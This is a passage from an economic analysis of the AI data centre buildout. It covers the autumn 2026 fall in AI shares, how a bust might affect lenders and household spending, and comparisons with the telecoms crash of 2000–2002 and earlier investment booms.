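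A run is more likely where investors can leave before a fund reports its losses. If a fund values its shares at $50 when they are worth $45, anyone who leaves at $50 gets $5 too much per share, at the expense of those who stay. Slow valuations therefore prevent panic only as long as investors believe them. When investors stop believing them, they have a reason to leave quickly, and the fund's main protection becomes its limits on withdrawals.

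Banks could have trouble with the October deal even while Anthropic is making its payments. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, and would normally sell much of it to other investors. If insurers and funds stopped buying, the banks might have to keep more of the $43.5 billion than they planned or sell it at a loss. They could probably afford this, since Broadcom supports the debt, but they would be able to lend less to later data centres, and perhaps to borrowers outside AI.

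## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record high on 6 October 2026 and then lost nearly 12% in a month. The fall was a small test of whether losses on AI shares spread to lenders and the wider economy. By early December, the debt of AI companies had also lost value, but other markets were mostly working normally.

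### From the October record to early December

The first sharp drop came on 8 October, when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was lower than many of them had thought. A much larger drop followed the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats made big gains. Shares had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years on 4 November (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*), but lost about $3 trillion the next day.

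The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, its biggest daily drop in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9% and AMD 17%. The selling went beyond chipmakers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the Dow, which covers 30 companies from many industries, fell 3.4%.

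Accounts differ on how far shares fell over the following two weeks. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) reports that on 17 November the S&P 500 was about 5% below its high and the Nasdaq about 11% below. The Boston University economist Kotlikoff (2026), in *The Market's Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?*, writes that by 20 November they had fallen 12% and 18%, and that investors had lost close to $10 trillion. Both can be right only if the S&P 500 lost another 7% in a few days, more than it lost on 5 November, so Kotlikoff's figures may be too high.

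Schmedders looks only at companies that supply the AI boom. By mid-November, these companies had lost $4.2 trillion in market value since June. AI shares rallied at the end of the month, but the PHLX index of chip companies still lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Shares fell again on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's growth had stalled. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was about half a percent below its close on 5 November, despite large swings in between.

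### Why investors sold

Most accounts of the fall on 5 November blame the elections. Gioino reports fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centre construction, and The Straits Times adds that analysts were already worried about delays, local opposition and funding. But shares had risen the day after the vote, which weakens this explanation. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the new governors could do, or the elections may have been one reason among several. EconoTimes notes that market coverage did not establish the elections as the sole cause.

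Investors also had doubts about profits. Schmedders reports that in mid-October the research firm Gartner projected that AI revenue through 2030 would fall $4.9 trillion short of what data centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Marketplace links some of the nervousness to scandals involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

Interest rates were rising too. The Bank of England attributes this partly to the conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices. Higher rates most reduce the value of companies whose profits are expected far in the future. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar of profit due in ten years is worth 68 cents today. At 5%, it is worth 61 cents, or 9% less.

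The cause of the fall matters for lenders. If states stopped new construction, computing power would stay scarce and existing chips and data centres would keep their value. Lenders to finished projects might benefit, while lenders to half-built ones would suffer. Weak demand for AI would hurt both groups. If fear of a building pause caused much of the fall, it tested the debt less severely than a fall caused by weak demand would have.

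### AI companies' debt

AI bonds lost value during the autumn, though Schmedders attributes this to the huge amount of new debt companies were selling. Bond prices can fall simply because borrowers want more money than investors will lend at the old interest rate. Existing bondholders still take a loss, and the next borrower has to pay more interest.

Fear also played a part, at least for the weakest borrowers. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds was above 16% just after the 5 November drop, according to a CNBC story that Furman cites, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record on 4 December, as shares were falling again. But lenders were still trying to tell good borrowers from bad ones, which they stop doing in a panic. Even among the weaker borrowers, Oracle raised $20 billion in November, while CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt.

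Pimco, the main buyer of Hyperion's bonds, had sold much of its AI debt before the worst of the fall. It had bought $18 billion of those bonds and, in April 2026, had put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre. By late October, Schmedders writes, Pimco had sold about half of each investment at a profit.

Pimco therefore sold roughly $14 billion of data centre debt. It sold at a profit, which suggests that many investors still wanted the bonds in October. But the sales passed the risk to new owners without reducing it. Pimco still owns the other half, and would find fewer buyers for it after a crash.

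### Other markets

In its November report, the Bank of England found that "spillovers across markets have been limited". The finding covers everything since July, including the Middle East conflict and worries about government debt, so it does not isolate the effect of the fall in AI shares. It is more reassuring in one way, because markets coped with several shocks at once.

The Bank reports that the market for British government bonds worked well, with normal gaps between buying and selling prices. It says the same of the repo market, which hedge funds depend on for short-term loans against those bonds. It also judged that British banks had been resilient.

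Hedge funds made some price swings worse, in AI shares and elsewhere. Traders told the Bank that hedge funds had also pushed up the interest rate on French government debt by cutting their borrowing. Many hedge funds make similar trades in several countries' bonds, so the trouble in France could have spread to Britain, but it had little effect there. Hedge funds had reduced their net repo borrowing somewhat since July, but their leverage was still high.

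Government bonds gave investors little protection, however. In many past crashes, investors moved money from shares into government bonds, which pushed up bond prices and reduced losses for anyone who held both. This time, government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest in two decades, so bond prices had fallen. The Bank of England attributes the high yields in Britain more to energy prices and steady economic growth than to fear. A pension fund with AI shares and government bonds could have lost money on both.

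### Data centre building and economic growth

A fall in AI shares can hurt people who own none if it leads companies to build less or households to spend less. Furman (2026) estimated both effects in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* using FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting.

Furman began with the spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which do not count towards GDP. The direct boost was therefore small:

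1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The model also allows for knock-on effects, such as construction workers' wages and the higher interest rates the Fed sets when demand is strong, but the final estimate is still about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices brings the estimate to 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

If data centre building fell back to trend and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the effects in the model would roughly reverse, and growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". Foreign suppliers make most of the equipment, so they would bear much of the loss of orders.

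Furman stresses that this is only one model. Its main weakness is that it represents a bust as a boom in reverse, whereas lenders can lose confidence much faster than they gained it. In a later post, Furman accepts that such models do not capture trouble in the financial system.

Other investment might not fill the gap either. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The boom may have caused some of that weakness, since in Furman's model it raises interest rates, which discourages housebuilding. If so, a bust would help other investment recover somewhat.

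The consultancy Capital Economics is gloomier. It expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, dragging down GDP (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17% below its October peak.

### How much would households cut back?

People tend to spend less when their investments lose value. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of yearly spending for each dollar of wealth gained or lost. Their estimates for shares differ by a factor of three.

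The highest of these, 3.2 cents, comes from *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021), which calculated it by comparing parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few. When share prices rose nationally, the places with more stock wealth gained more jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell to the whole country. A general boom should have helped both kinds of business, so extra spending by local shareholders is the most likely explanation.

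The economist Menzie Chinn uses a lower figure in Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), citing research by Federal Reserve economists that puts the effect at 3.4 cents per dollar in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. They attribute the decline to the growing concentration of wealth, since rich people spend less of each extra dollar. At 2.6 cents, the loss of $3 trillion in early November would reduce spending by about $80 billion a year, or 0.35% of all household spending.

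Furman's estimate is the lowest, at about 1 cent. In a post on consumers, Furman argues that households have little to cut back because they did not spend much more as the market rose. Shares have made households far richer over the past five years, but their spending is not an unusually large share of GDP.

The economist Dean Baker suggests in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) that the missing spending went into houses. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a home has risen about 20% more than the cost of renting one. Homeowners may think of their larger mortgage payments as spending, but official statistics count a house purchase as investment. In those statistics, the housing that owners provide for themselves is worth $2,652 billion a year. An extra 20% would be $530 billion of hidden spending, or 1.6% of GDP.

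Baker calls this idea speculative, and the figure is probably too high because it adds 20% to the costs of all homeowners, including those who bought before prices rose and usually have fixed mortgage payments. But even a third of Baker's adjustment would be more than half a percent of GDP, so Furman's figure of 1 cent may be somewhat low.

The economists Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2% growth in American household spending in 2025 to stock wealth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026). That would be about 0.7% of GDP in a single year, more than double what Furman's model gives for the whole rise in AI shares.

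### What a deeper fall would do to spending

In another November post, Furman estimated that the S&P 500 could fall by 25% if AI is a bubble, with 35% as a pessimistic case and 50% as a very unlikely worst case, according to 每经网's *前白宫经济顾问警告：若AI泡沫破裂，标普500或下跌25%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Furman is not certain that AI is a bubble, and thinks prices are not obviously detached from reality.

*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, reaches the same 25% with a simple calculation. The ratio of share prices to company profits is about 40. If it fell to 30, slightly above its 1989–2019 average, and profits did not change, shares would lose a quarter of their value. Falls of this size are unusual, but Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, count five falls of more than 25% in the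 S&P 500 since the middle of the twentieth century.

The table uses the lowest and highest wealth effects, a stock market worth $80 trillion (the value implied by Baker's figures), and GDP of about $33 trillion.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Yearly spending cut at 1 cent | Yearly spending cut at 3.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the S&P 500 by 17 November) | $4 trillion | $40 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $130 billion (0.4%) |
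| 25% | $20 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $640 billion (1.9%) |
| 35% | $28 trillion | $280 billion (0.8%) | $900 billion (2.7%) |
| 50% | $40 trillion | $400 billion (1.2%) | $1,280 billion (3.9%) |

The difference between the estimates hardly matters after a 5% fall, but after a 25% fall the lower one implies a year of weak growth and the higher one could mean a recession. Baker calculates that a 30% fall would cut spending by $720 billion, and thinks that this, together with the end of the AI investment boom, would almost certainly cause a recession.

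Economists also disagree about how much of the market American households own. Baker's estimate of $720 billion is 3.6 times EPI's $200 billion. Baker assumes a 30% fall instead of 25%, which explains a factor of 1.2, and a spending cut of 3 cents per dollar of lost wealth instead of 2, which explains a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 2 arises because Baker counts the whole $80 trillion market, while EPI counts the shares owned by households, worth about $40 trillion. Foreigners own some of the $80 trillion and would cut their spending outside the United States, but Americans also own shares through pension funds. The true figure is probably between $40 trillion and $80 trillion, which would make every amount in the table too high by up to half.

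Mitra and Rapach of the Atlanta Fed modelled the same three falls as Furman and were more worried. They project "sizable by historical standards" declines in household spending, and find that spending responds more strongly to the stock market than it used to. This finding and the decline from 3.4 to 2.6 cents that Chinn cites can both be true if stock wealth has grown enough relative to household spending. Growth of 31% would cancel out the smaller effect per dollar. According to Chinn, shares now make up 31% of household wealth, compared with 26% in 2000.

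Rich households would make most of the cuts in spending. Mark Zandi of Moody's argues that the richest 20% are driving American spending and depend on high share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). They could keep paying their mortgages after a crash, which would help banks. But the waiters and builders who work for them might lose their jobs, even though they own few shares.

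### What the autumn fall tested

AI shares fell quickly in autumn 2026 and some hedge funds had to cut their borrowing, but the funds did not bring down the price of everything else they owned. A fall of this size can evidently happen without starting a chain of fire sales.

The fall provides much weaker evidence about lenders' losses, because owners lose their money first. The lender in the first section's example lost a quarter of its loan when the data centre's value fell by 40%, but it would have lost nothing in a 12% fall. Lenders could therefore lose nothing in several falls like this one and still lose heavily in a deeper one.

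The fall also left the main source of lenders' income intact. The largest customers were still planning to spend more, and S&P expected Meta's capital spending to rise by more than half in 2027. Lenders have been through a period of investor doubt about the AI boom, but not a cut in orders by a customer such as Meta or OpenAI.

The fall had also had too little time to affect household spending fully. People usually adjust their spending over a year or more, and they may ignore a loss they expect to recover. A lasting fall would be harder to ignore, and it would force companies such as CoreWeave and OpenAI to raise money at much lower valuations just as their largest bills came due.

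## The telecoms crash of 2000–2002

In the telecoms crash, customers stopped spending, whereas the largest customers kept spending when AI shares fell in autumn 2026. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to build fibre-optic networks, and many went bankrupt when the expected traffic did not arrive. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the United States had a recession in 2001, but no large bank failed.

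In a September 2002 speech, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan said that telecoms companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion in 1998–2001. The borrowing paid for fibre, and it also helped European phone companies spend over €100 billion on licences for new mobile networks.

### How companies laid too much fibre

Forecasts of internet traffic were far too high. In the late 1990s, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 2,000, while doubling once a year would multiply it by eight.

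By a common estimate, American companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre between 1996 and 2001, and analysts at the time thought less than 5% of it was in use. These figures exaggerate the waste. The mileage counts every strand, so a mile of cable with 200 strands counts as 200 miles. Digging the trench also costs far more than the fibre, so a sensible company lays spare strands even if it forecasts demand correctly. The real waste was the duplicate trenches that several companies dug along the same routes to win the same customers.

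The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) models a similar race among AI companies. If companies expect only a few winners, each spends more to be one of them, although the extra spending does little to enlarge the prize. The industry's combined surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) shrinks as spending rises and can turn negative if AI disappoints.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

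Lucent, once the equipment arm of AT&T, sold switches and optical gear to the new networks. Many of its customers were start-ups that could not afford the equipment, so Lucent lent them the money. Tech Monitor describes Lucent as the most aggressive lender in a group of suppliers that included Nortel and Motorola. By the end of the boom, the company had extended $8.1 billion of credit, though customers had not drawn all of it, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*.

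Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. Lucent had agreed to provide up to $2 billion, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. RCR Wireless reports that Lucent lent more than $700 million but did not make another payment of over $90 million due on 30 March 2001. Winstar then defaulted on several loans, filed for bankruptcy in April, and sued Lucent for $10 billion. Lucent denied any wrongdoing and said that Winstar owed it money.

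The downturn that left Winstar needing more money had also left Lucent, its lender, short of cash. Lucent's shares had lost about 77% of their value in 2000, and in February 2001 it had to arrange $6.5 billion of new financing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing* reported. Lucent also could not easily avoid losses by getting repaid early. A bankruptcy court later ordered it to pay Winstar's estate about $240 million, mainly to return a repayment it had obtained four months before the bankruptcy.

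In its 2001 and 2002 financial years, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for loans and bills that customers might not pay. Over the same two years, it recorded $12.5 billion of charges for restructuring and for assets that had lost value, while its annual sales fell from about $21 billion to $12 billion. The collapse in orders therefore hurt Lucent much more than the bad loans did. By 17 December 2001, its shares had fallen to $6.30, according to Treasury & Risk (2002), from a peak of more than $80 two years earlier.

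Investors had trouble seeing the danger because suppliers reported customer loans in different ways. A researcher quoted by eWeek said that Cisco's investors did not know that 30% of its revenue came from such financing. That figure looks too high, since the $1.1 billion of financing that eWeek attributes to Cisco was about 5% of its yearly revenue. Lucent settled a case in which the SEC, the American markets regulator, accused it of a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included improperly recording a $125 million software sale to Winstar.

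### WorldCom and Global Crossing

WorldCom grew by buying other phone companies, and in 2001 it sold nearly $12 billion of bonds. When revenue fell short of expectations, its managers recorded the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as investments in equipment. This spread the cost over many years and made WorldCom look profitable. The fraud eventually came to about $11 billion. WorldCom's bonds were rated investment grade until May 2002. It filed for bankruptcy that July with $46 billion of liabilities, nearly a quarter of the total for all large American companies that filed in the first nine months of the year.

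WorldCom's shareholders lost everything, and most bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. Banks that had sold the company's bonds later paid about $6 billion to settle investors' claims. An AI company that assumes its chips will last six years also spreads their cost over a longer period, but investors can see that assumption and disagree with it.

Global Crossing built undersea and long-distance cables around the world. Its shares were once worth more than $40 billion, although it had never made a steady profit. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. It failed because it had borrowed to build capacity that rivals were also building and the price of carrying data collapsed, not because of a huge fraud like WorldCom's.

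### Why no banking crisis followed

The losses fell mostly on investors who had borrowed little. Bond funds, pension funds and insurers held much of the debt, and banks had split their loans among themselves. About 25 banks made WorldCom's last big bank loan, of $2.65 billion, lending roughly $100 million each.

Suppose a bond fund with no borrowed money had 2% of its assets in WorldCom bonds and recovered 36 cents on the dollar. It would lose 1.3% of its value. A bank with $8 of capital per $100 of assets would lose 16% of its capital if it held the same share of its assets in those bonds. Neither would fail, but the bank could not absorb many such losses.

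No major financial institution defaulted during the crash. CFO's *Capitalism and Its Troubles*, a survey of finance from the time, found regulators surprised by how well the system had coped. One said that terrorism, Enron's collapse and Argentina's default should have brought down at least one large international institution. Bank Systems & Technology reports Greenspan's view that new financial instruments had let banks pass credit risk to institutions with far less leverage. He was right that the risk had moved, but the 2008 crisis showed that derivatives do not guarantee that risk ends up with those who can bear it.

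The Federal Reserve also helped by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which made mortgages cheaper and supported household spending while businesses cut investment. Lower rates could not save companies like Winstar, which needed customers more than cheaper loans. About 11% of high-yield corporate bonds, the riskier kind, defaulted in the first nine months of 2002.

### Who bought the networks

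Buyers acquired some of the bankrupt networks for a few cents on the dollar.

| Network | Earlier value or debt | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Winstar | About $5 billion of assets on its books | IDT paid $42.5 million |
| Tyco's undersea cables | About $3 billion to build | India's VSNL paid $130 million |
| Global Crossing | $12.4 billion of debt | ST Telemedia, from Singapore, paid $250 million for 61.5% |

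These purchase prices make the deals look better than they were, because some networks still cost more to run than they earned. But the new owners did not have to repay the old debt, so they could charge prices so low that they would have bankrupted the builders. This hurt surviving rivals and helped internet companies and their users.

The industry then consolidated, and the strongest companies ended up with much of what the failed ones had built. Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom for about $8.5 billion in 2006, Alcatel merged with Lucent the same year, and Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011.

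Taxpayers in the United States mostly did not fund rescues of telecoms companies, but taxpayers in France did. France Télécom had about €70 billion of debt by 2002, and the French state, its majority owner, offered it a €9 billion loan. The company never drew on the loan, but the state put about €9 billion into its share sale the following year. France Télécom was a profitable business with millions of customers, so the state was protecting an essential service as well as its own investment.

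### Fibre and chips

| | Telecoms boom | AI buildout |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the main asset | Fibre: 25 years or more | Chips: three to six years |
| Use of capacity | Most fibre unused | Computing power scarce |
| Main spenders | Start-ups and indebted phone companies | Mostly profitable hyperscalers |
| Main lenders | Bond investors, banks and suppliers | The same groups, plus private credit |

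The difference in asset life matters most to creditors. If demand takes three years to catch up with supply, fibre with a 25-year life still has 22 years of use left, or 88%, while chips with a five-year life have only two years left, or 40%, and must compete with newer chips. Buyers would therefore pay less for idle chips, and lenders would recover less. The building, which accounts for roughly a quarter of a data centre's cost, has a longer life, like fibre.

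But a glut of short-lived equipment also ends sooner. If the industry stopped buying chips that last five years, about a fifth of its capacity would wear out each year, and the surviving owners could raise their prices. Unused fibre kept prices low for much longer.

Telecoms equipment was scarce in 2000, as computing power is now. Today's shortage is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the AI boom is different, though it is the best evidence there is. Cisco's customers ordered more equipment than they needed so that they would be sure of getting some, and in spring 2001 Cisco wrote off over $2 billion of inventory that it could not sell. The BIS warns that AI companies may respond to shortages similarly, by signing long contracts for capacity they turn out not to need.

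The main spenders' profits are a stronger reason for optimism. France Télécom's debt was more than four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, while most hyperscalers owe about one year's earnings or less. They would probably repay their lenders even if the data centres were a poor investment. The neoclouds and OpenAI are more like the telecoms start-ups, because they need new money to keep growing.

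Private credit is harder to compare because it was tiny in 2000. The BIS finds that direct lending funds, the main private credit lenders, now have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology, after quadrupling this lending in five years. These funds borrow more than ordinary bond funds but far less than banks. Losses on their loans may take longer to appear than losses on telecoms bonds did, because the bonds traded publicly and everyone could see their prices fall.

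The dot-com investment boom was much broader than the telecoms buildout because it included computers and software for ordinary businesses. Relative to the economy, it was twice the size that the AI boom had reached by mid-2025. Aldasoro and colleagues find that total investment in information technology has reached 5% of US GDP, above its 2000 peak. They add that companies that use the technology drove the earlier boom, while companies that produce it are driving the current one. The current boom therefore depends on the plans of far fewer companies.

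### Canals, railways and electricity

The BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real breakthrough but attracted capital "in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify", and each ended in a recession.

The earlier booms relied on different sources of money. American states borrowed to build many of the canals, and eight states defaulted in the early 1840s, so taxpayers and foreign bondholders took much of the loss. Britain's railway investors bought shares with a small deposit and had to pay the rest when the company asked for it, sometimes after prices had fallen. Electrification is the weakest comparison, because bank failures and monetary policy did much to turn the 1929 crash into the Great Depression.

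Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) cites the BIS report as evidence that AI has "dwarfed" earlier bubbles. But the BIS chart measures investment as a multiple of its level before each boom, so a boom that starts from a low base can look very large. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847, far above AI investment's share of the American economy today.

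The BIS also chose booms that ended badly. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the American shale oil boom of the mid-2010s was about as large relative to GDP as the AI boom. When oil prices fell, many drillers went bankrupt, but the United States avoided a recession. Cheaper fuel helped other businesses and households, as cheaper computing would help companies that use AI.

### The ECB's comparison with the dot-com years

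In *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue that share prices will probably fall even if investors are behaving rationally. At first, a new technology affects a few companies, and investors can limit the risk by owning many other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, they cannot avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

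For example, a company that earns $10 a year forever is worth $200 to investors who want a 5% return. If the technology succeeds and raises the company's profit to $12, but investors now want 7%, its shares are worth $171, or 14% less. This argument applies much less to debt, since a company with higher profits can repay its loans more easily.

In its November review, the ECB puts more weight on borrowing. Kitson (2026), in *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*, reports that the ECB is concerned about record technology debt and warns that the recent collapse of an American hedge fund shows the danger of buying AI shares with borrowed money. By contrast, the typical bond fund of 2001 could lose money without a lender forcing it to sell.

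Andersson and colleagues also think governments and central banks have less room to respond than in the dot-com years. Interest rates have been rising, which in principle leaves more room to cut them, but energy prices have recently been pushing inflation up. In 2001 inflation was low and falling, so the Federal Reserve could cut quickly. An AI bust would ease some of the pressure on prices by reducing demand for electricity and equipment, but central banks might wait for inflation to fall before cutting as far as they did in 2001.

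## Would the losses spread? Estimates for the whole system

Telecoms debt did little harm to banks in 2002 because most of the investors who owned it had borrowed little themselves. Whether AI debt would be as harmless depends on how much of it could go bad and who owns it.

### How much lenders could lose

In his Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp adds up the debt behind the AI buildout and estimates how much lenders would lose in a severe market fall. In his scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion and lenders permanently lose $60–140 billion, or roughly $1 for every $100 that shareholders lose.

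The gap is so wide because a fall in share prices doesn't stop a data centre's tenant from paying rent. Loans secured on shares run into trouble first, since the lender can demand more collateral as soon as prices drop. Loans secured on chips become harder to renew once lenders revalue the chips. A loan to a data centre with a financially sound tenant may be unaffected.

Hepp counts about $1,065 billion of debt, so the losses come to 6–13% of the total. Nearly half of the debt is hyperscaler bonds, which Hepp expects to fall in price rather than default. If those bonds lost nothing, the other lenders would lose 11–26% of their money. The table shows one way to reach the top of the range, using Hepp's amounts and invented loss rates.

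| Kind of debt | Amount ($ billion) | Share lost | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | 520 | 3% | 16 |
| Project and data centre loans | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Private credit | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Loans secured on chips and similar assets | 35 | 50% | 18 |
| Total | 1,065 | 13% | 140 |

Several of the assumptions look optimistic. A loss of $10–14 trillion is 13–18% of an $80 trillion stock market, which is smaller than the 25% fall that Furman thinks possible if AI is a bubble. Hepp calls the share losses an illustration, so a worse fall is quite possible.

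If Oracle alone defaulted on its $125 billion of debt and lenders recovered 40%, they would lose $75 billion, more than Hepp's lower estimate.

The total may also be too low. The $200 billion of private credit is Hepp's estimate, and Hepp leaves out loans from suppliers to their customers because nobody can measure them reliably. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve puts public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans. Adding Hepp's figures for project loans, private credit and chip loans brings the total to almost $1.6 trillion. At the same loss rates, losses would be $90–210 billion. That range is probably a little high, because some project debt is public and is counted twice, and strong companies owe much of the extra debt.

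Hepp's figure also covers only permanent losses. Suppose investors demanded two percentage points more interest on the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, and each point lowered the bonds' price by 7%. The bonds would lose about $73 billion of market value even if none defaulted.

Even $210 billion would be less than 1% of American GDP, but small direct losses do not rule out a crisis. In July 2007, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate that some estimates of losses on subprime mortgages were between $50 billion and $100 billion. Those estimates are close to Hepp's range, yet the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. The damage depended on who bore the losses and how frightened lenders reacted.

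### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England's estimate is far larger because it measures the hyperscalers' potential exposure, which the Bank puts at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes, this includes the debt they have already issued, plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (promises to lend or pay if other funding fails). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, and says that the figure is not a loss.

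For example, suppose a company has issued $10 billion of bonds and has $20 billion of leases, orders for $15 billion of chips, and a guarantee of up to $5 billion on someone else's data centre. Its potential exposure is $50 billion. If demand for AI then falls, and the leases and chips turn out to be worth half of what the company promised to pay, it loses $10 billion on the leases, $7.5 billion on the chips and perhaps $2.5 billion on the guarantee. The total is $20 billion, spread over many years. The company's bondholders, landlords and suppliers lose nothing as long as it can pay.

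The Federal Reserve made a similar count, with Broadcom and Nvidia in place of SpaceX. These seven companies have about $800 billion of ordinary debt, more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that they must pay for even if they don't use what they bought. Lichtenberg notes that the Fed did not discount these promises to their present value. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 20 years therefore counts as $20 billion, although at 5% interest it is worth only about $12.5 billion today.

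These totals are more useful as a guide to who would bear the losses. If demand falls, developers and chipmakers can still expect the money that hyperscalers have promised to pay them, so the promises move losses from weak companies to strong ones.

### The argument for a financial crisis

Judge, in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, argues that an AI bust could cause a run like that of 2007, when short-term lenders stopped funding firms that held risky mortgage assets. Brian Judge directs research at a programme on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley. With the central banks' concerns added, the argument has five premises:

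1. The exposures are large.
2. They depend on a few customers.
3. Many of the investors who hold them have borrowed heavily or could face withdrawals.
4. Banks lend to those investors.
5. Governments have less room to respond than in earlier crises.

### Are the exposures large?

Borrowing has grown fast. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Judge writes that data centre debt will exceed mortgage debt by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That is very hard to believe, because American households owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and AI borrowers would have to add about $3 trillion of debt every year for four years to reach that level.

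Judge argues more convincingly that a data centre can be busy and still fail to cover its debts. He cites David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who estimates that the roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers are spending in 2026 must bring in about $1.5 trillion from final customers over the life of the equipment. Over five years, paying for that single year of building would take $300 billion a year, or six times OpenAI's current revenue.

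Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, is less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the boom is still limited, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He said the large cloud companies' total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecoms companies in the cycle that began in 1995, which ended without a banking crisis. AI debt could therefore hurt many investors, but its size alone would not bring down the financial system.

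### Do they depend on a few customers?

The evidence for common exposure is strong. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the large computing contracts that outsiders can trace. Hepp points out that one contract can be counted in several places. The company renting out the computers counts it as future revenue, its lender as the cash that will repay the loan, and the customer as a purchase.

Suppose a fund has ten loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least half of the loans default is 0.16%. If all ten depend on one customer with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten default is 10%. The fund loses the same amount on average in both cases, but it is far more likely to be ruined in the second.

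The suppliers' investments in their customers add to the danger. According to Barr, large cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups. That is a small part of the suppliers' assets, but the companies that receive the money depend on it. A supplier could therefore stop investing with little harm to itself and leave its customer unable to pay anyone else.

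However, some of the largest customers are among the richest companies in the world. A loan repaid from rent paid by Microsoft is safer than one repaid from rent paid by ten start-ups, even though it looks less diversified. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed expects large technology companies may absorb losses from weaker ones. This protection is much weaker for loans that depend on OpenAI, and it would also weaken if many borrowers called on the same guarantor at once.

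### Have the holders borrowed, or could they face withdrawals?

Borrowing varies greatly by type of investor, and hedge funds have borrowed the most. Their leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a few funds account for much of it, according to 樊. The largest life insurers also have high leverage by historical standards. By July 2026, the Bank of England had found that borrowing to invest in shares had "increased significantly", according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

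Most of this hedge fund money is in trades in government bonds, interest rate contracts and shares, rather than in data centre loans. Barr thinks a fire sale by these funds is a greater danger than direct losses on AI debt.

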